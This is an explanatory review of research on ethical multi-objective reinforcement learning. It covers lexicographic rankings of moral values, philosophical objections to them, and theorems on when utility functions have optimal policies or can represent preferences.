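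Safety and comfort rank above achievement but have smaller weights. The weights reflect how much incentive the agent needs, given the size of the rewards and what it would gain by misbehaving, rather than how important each value is. The car can fully satisfy safety and comfort at the same time, so this version doesn't test the ranking between them. In the 2026 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the ranking, which is better evidence that the ranking matters.

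The authors measured the algorithm's running time in artificial grid worlds with two to nine values. In the 2023 version, with a grid size of 7, the algorithm took 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, about 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven, where the grid had 823,543 states. Almost every configuration with more than seven values took over ten hours. Computing the convex hull took nearly all of the time. The running time grows exponentially with the number of values, but each added value also made the grid seven times larger, so the test does not show how much of the increase comes from the values themselves.

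### Objections to the ranking

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) assess the 2026 article using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other standards have in common. They find the article's approach much closer to their own analysis than the two other proposals they examine. One of those, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, combines a video game's points with moral penalties, and they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. Giving each value its own reward avoids this problem and leaves room for different kinds of moral reasons.

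Their first objection is that a fixed ranking ignores context. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but most philosophers think that promises can matter more than welfare in other situations.

In the workshop paper, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues note that ethicists treat the main principles of bioethics as equally important in general but often put some first in a particular application. A designer can also choose a ranking for each application and change it easily. The rewards can depend on context too, since the same action can earn different amounts in different states, as with taking apples from the donation box. But an agent has only one ranking within an environment, even if it meets situations that call for different rankings, so the designer would have to foresee every exception and write it into the rewards.

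The lexicographic order creates a more serious problem than the one the critics raise. Because lower values only break ties, no amount of comfort or achievement can make up for the smallest loss of safety. The simulated car can reach its destination without any risk, but if every route carried a tiny risk of hitting someone, the ethical policy would be not to drive at all.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as a moral value, because they consider it a matter of self-interest. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would pursue its own goal only within the limits of morality. Because achievement can rank higher, they conclude that the agent is "sometimes trained to behave immorally". Schwartz's list only weakly supports counting achievement as a moral value, because it describes what people care about, and not everything people care about is a moral value.

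This objection is easy to answer, since the proofs also hold when achievement is ranked last, as it is in the 2023 car experiment. How much the looser rule matters depends on what ranks below achievement. A sales agent that puts closing a deal above honesty is obviously immoral, but a car that puts arriving on time above its passenger's comfort may not be.

The method also takes the ranking as given. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead learn value systems from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Their algorithm groups people with similar priorities and learns a set of weights and a policy for each group. With these weights, a large gain on one value can make up for a small loss on another. Rodríguez-Soto's earlier objection to learning values from people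 also applies to this approach.

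## What has the later theoretical work established?

In later theoretical work, Rodríguez-Soto examined which preferences over several objectives an agent can maximise. A utility function expresses such preferences by turning results on the objectives into one number. A weighted sum of rewards is a simple utility function, and in a finite environment it always has an optimal policy. But many preferences are more complicated. A user may, for instance, want balanced results or stop caring about an objective once it reaches a certain level.

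Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, questioned two assumptions behind most research in the field: that every utility function has a policy that maximises it, and that a utility function can express every preference. Researchers rely on both when they don't know the user's preferences in advance. They compute a set of candidate policies, each optimal for some utility function, and let the user choose later. According to the standard reference *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a utility function ranks all policies and so reduces the problem to a single objective. But there may be no best policy in that ranking, just as there is no largest number below 2.

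The 2024 paper, written with the two doctoral supervisors, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026), a sole-authored article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, generalises the 2024 results. It adds a second way of applying utility functions, drops the requirement that they cover outcomes that can never occur, and shows when existing algorithms are good enough.

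### Average results and single runs

Chance can make the same policy give different results from run to run. A designer can average the results of many runs and apply the utility function to the average (scalarised expected returns), or apply the function to each run and then average the utilities (expected scalarised returns). Rodríguez-Soto illustrates the first method with a commuter who follows a navigation system every day and cares about average travel time over months or years. The example for the second is a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment and cannot average out a bad outcome.

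The two criteria always agree when utility is a weighted sum, but *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that they can lead to different optimal policies when the utility function is nonlinear. Suppose utility is the product of two results. An even mix of (1, 9) and (9, 1) has an average result of (5, 5), which has a utility of 25, but each run has a utility of 9. A policy that always gives (4, 4) has a utility of 16, so it is worse under the average-result criterion but better under the single-run criterion. *AETDICE* (2026) works through a similar case with logarithms, in which the best policy mixes two actions evenly under one criterion and always takes a third action under the other.

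### Utility functions with no best policy

The Chebyshev function, a well-known utility function in the field, scores a result by its distance from a reference point and counts only the objective with the largest weighted distance:

*u*(**x**) = −max *wᵢ* |*rᵢ* − *xᵢ*|.

In the example that both papers use, the reference point **r** is (3.5, 20) and the weights are 1 and 1/19. The agent's only action in the first state earns (1, 0) and leads to the second state. There it chooses between an action that earns (2, 20) and one that earns (3, 1), and either action ends the run. The example does not discount later rewards.

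| Action in the second state | Total from first state | Utility | Total from second state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns (2, 20) | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
| Earns (3, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

The total (3, 20), for example, scores −0.5 because it is 0.5 away from the reference point on the first objective and 0 away on the second. The (2, 20) action is better for an agent that starts in the first state, and the (3, 1) action is better for one that starts in the second, so no deterministic policy is best for both starting states. Choosing at random does not remove the conflict under the average-result criterion, because the best mix takes the (2, 20) action 75% of the time when the agent starts in the first state but 25% of the time when it starts in the second.

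Researchers already knew that deterministic policies can fail in this way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also found the same conflict, in the same environment, for the function √(*x*² + 1) + *y*/20. This function is smooth and, for the results in question, always rises when either objective improves, so even having both properties does not guarantee a policy that is best in every state. The 2026 article gives a similar example for single runs, with the function *x*² + *y*².

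Rodríguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it looks optimal from the starting state but later takes actions that are suboptimal from the state the agent has reached. Most algorithms evaluate only the starting state, so they can't detect this. They will also choose a policy that is best only in the starting state over one that is best in every other state.

Whether this is a defect depends on whether past results still count. An agent that arrives from the first state already has 1 point on the first objective, and with that point included, the (2, 20) action is still right. The conflict appears because the calculation for the second state starts again from zero. A policy with memory could do best from both starting points by acting differently in the second state depending on whether it began there or came from the first. Rodriguez-Soto says that policies with memory would not help, but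 the proof assumes that a policy behaves the same way in the second state in both cases. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) confirm the narrower point that choosing an achievable result separately for each starting state can give a combination that no single policy can achieve, among the policies they study, which ignore the past.

Some utility functions have no best policy even from a single state. In the 2026 article's example, an agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility of an average result (*x*, *y*) is *x*/2 + *y*, plus a bonus of 1 if *x* is above zero. If the agent takes (1, 0) with probability *p* above zero, its average result is (*p*, 1 − *p*) and its utility is 2 − *p*/2, which rises as *p* shrinks. At *p* = 0, the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. The agent can therefore get arbitrarily close to a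 utility of 2 but never reach it.

This example replaces a weaker one from 2024. The function in the earlier example, 1/|*x* − *y*|, counted as increasing only because no achievable result in that environment was better than another on both objectives. An agent that takes (1, 0) 1% of the time already gets 1.995, so a designer who accepts a nearly optimal policy can mostly ignore the problem.

### When a best policy does exist

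Under the average-result criterion, an optimal policy exists from any given state if the utility function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps like the bonus above. The policy may have to choose actions at random. The proof relies on the fact that the achievable average results form a closed and bounded region, on which a continuous function always has a maximum.

Rodríguez-Soto gives a stricter condition that guarantees one policy is best in every state. The utility function must be a weighted sum, with or without an added constant, or a strictly increasing function of one. Applying an increasing function, such as an exponential, changes the scores but not which policy scores highest, so the problem still reduces to a single reward. A deterministic policy is then enough. A policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal in every state it reaches, which justifies using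 the usual algorithms for these functions. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other functions may have optimal policies in particular environments.

The guarantees are weaker for single runs, where only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, are sure to have a policy that is best in every state. Even with a single objective, the best choice can depend on where the agent starts. In one of the article's examples, an agent earns 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 10 or 30. The utility function rises most steeply between 10 and 20. The gamble is worth 300 and the safe option 290 for an agent that starts by earning the 10, but they are worth 155 and 181 for one that starts at the choice.

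The article also says that, for single runs and a continuous utility function, any given starting state has an optimal policy that needs no memory. This assumes that policies without memory can produce every total that policies with memory can, which Rodriguez-Soto believes but does not prove.

The assumption is not enough. Suppose an agent can earn (1, 0) or (0, 1) at every step, each reward is worth half as much as the one before, and the utility is the smaller of the two totals. Taking (1, 0) once and (0, 1) at every later step gives exactly 1 on both objectives, the best possible result. A policy without memory must either repeat one action forever, which scores 0, or choose at random. Random choice can come arbitrarily close to equal totals in some runs, which is all the assumption requires, but not in every run. The article's argument therefore shows only that a best policy exists among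 those without memory.

Other researchers have avoided this restriction. Peng, Tian and Fain developed an algorithm for single runs, and its policies keep track of the time and the rewards collected so far. Rodríguez-Soto likewise expects that algorithms for this criterion will need policies that depend on more than the current state.

### Preferences that no utility function reproduces

The second assumption fails for the lexicographic order, the ranking that Rodríguez-Soto and co-authors used for moral values. Suppose an agent can earn (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the first objective always takes priority. The utility function 10*x* + *y* ranks these results correctly, with values of 10, 1 and 11. But an agent that earns (1, 1) 99% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise averages (0.99, 1). The lexicographic order ranks this below (1, 0), because 0.99 is less than 1, whereas the utility function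 ranks it above, at 10.9 against 10. A weight of 1,000 on the first objective would correct this case but fail for a mix even closer to (1, 1). Rodríguez-Soto illustrates the problem only with mixes of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which 10*x* + *y* ranks correctly, but the conclusion holds.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of policies, except in trivial cases such as objectives that always agree. Rodriguez-Soto also cites the economist Gérard Debreu's proof that some lexicographic orders have no utility function.

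In the example, however, 10*x* + *y* still correctly ranks (1, 1) first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as a preference, even if it ranks the others differently. The proof for rankings of moral values compares only deterministic policies, but it still holds because, under a weighted sum, a mix of policies can never beat the best policy in the mix. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), an independent theory of lexicographic preferences, also shows that one policy can be best from every state, so lexicographic preferences avoid the conflict in the Chebyshev example.

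Both papers prove a more general theorem for average results. A quasi-representative function exists if the preference can compare any two results, is transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and has a best policy in each state. The proof builds the function by giving the best result in each state a positive number and every other result 0. This function is of little use for learning, because the designer must already know the best results, and a nearly best result gets the same 0 as the worst one.

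The 2026 article extends the theorem to single runs, but the extension fails for some preferences. Suppose two people want the same indivisible object, and the user would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Every run ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of those two results. That average cannot be higher than both, so no utility function makes the coin toss the only best policy, even though the preference meets all three conditions. The error in the proof is that it treats the expected utility of each policy as a free choice, when the utilities of the individual results already determine it.

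### What matters for ethical rewards

The negative results do not undermine the thesis or Rodríguez-Soto's work with colleagues on value systems, because both use weighted sums, which always have a best policy. The weights only need to make the right policy score highest, and they don't have to rank all the others correctly.

That is enough if the agent finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate prefer to compare whole rankings because learning algorithms often don't find it in complex environments. If the first objective in the example were safety, an agent with the reward 10*x* + *y* that missed the optimum could choose (0.99, 1) over the safer (1, 0). This is a concern for the deep-learning versions of the method. To cover them, Rodriguez-Soto introduces near-representative functions, whose optimal policies only have to come within a small margin of the preferred results, and gives the approximate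 method of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues as an example. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress, applies a similar idea to an agent that must always put safety before its task. But the definition of near-representative functions concerns policies that are optimal for the utility function, so it doesn't protect against an agent that fails to learn one.

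The negative results are more relevant to *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025), which designs protocols for organisations such as fire departments. It assumes only that the function combining an organisation's values is strictly increasing, and it computes every protocol that cannot be improved on one value without doing worse on another. The decision-makers then choose from this set. A theorem in the 2026 article shows that an increasing function may have no best protocol, although requiring the function to be continuous as well would solve this for average results.

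Most of the remaining theory concerns multi-objective learning in general. Neither paper includes experiments. Rodríguez-Soto wants to find conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, especially for nonlinear functions such as Chebyshev's, and to identify environments in which more utility functions have optimal policies. The article also proposes developing ways to measure whether a policy is optimal in every state, and algorithms that use them, starting with tabular settings. Other plans are to extend the theory to infinitely many states and, according to the 2024 paper, to several agents.
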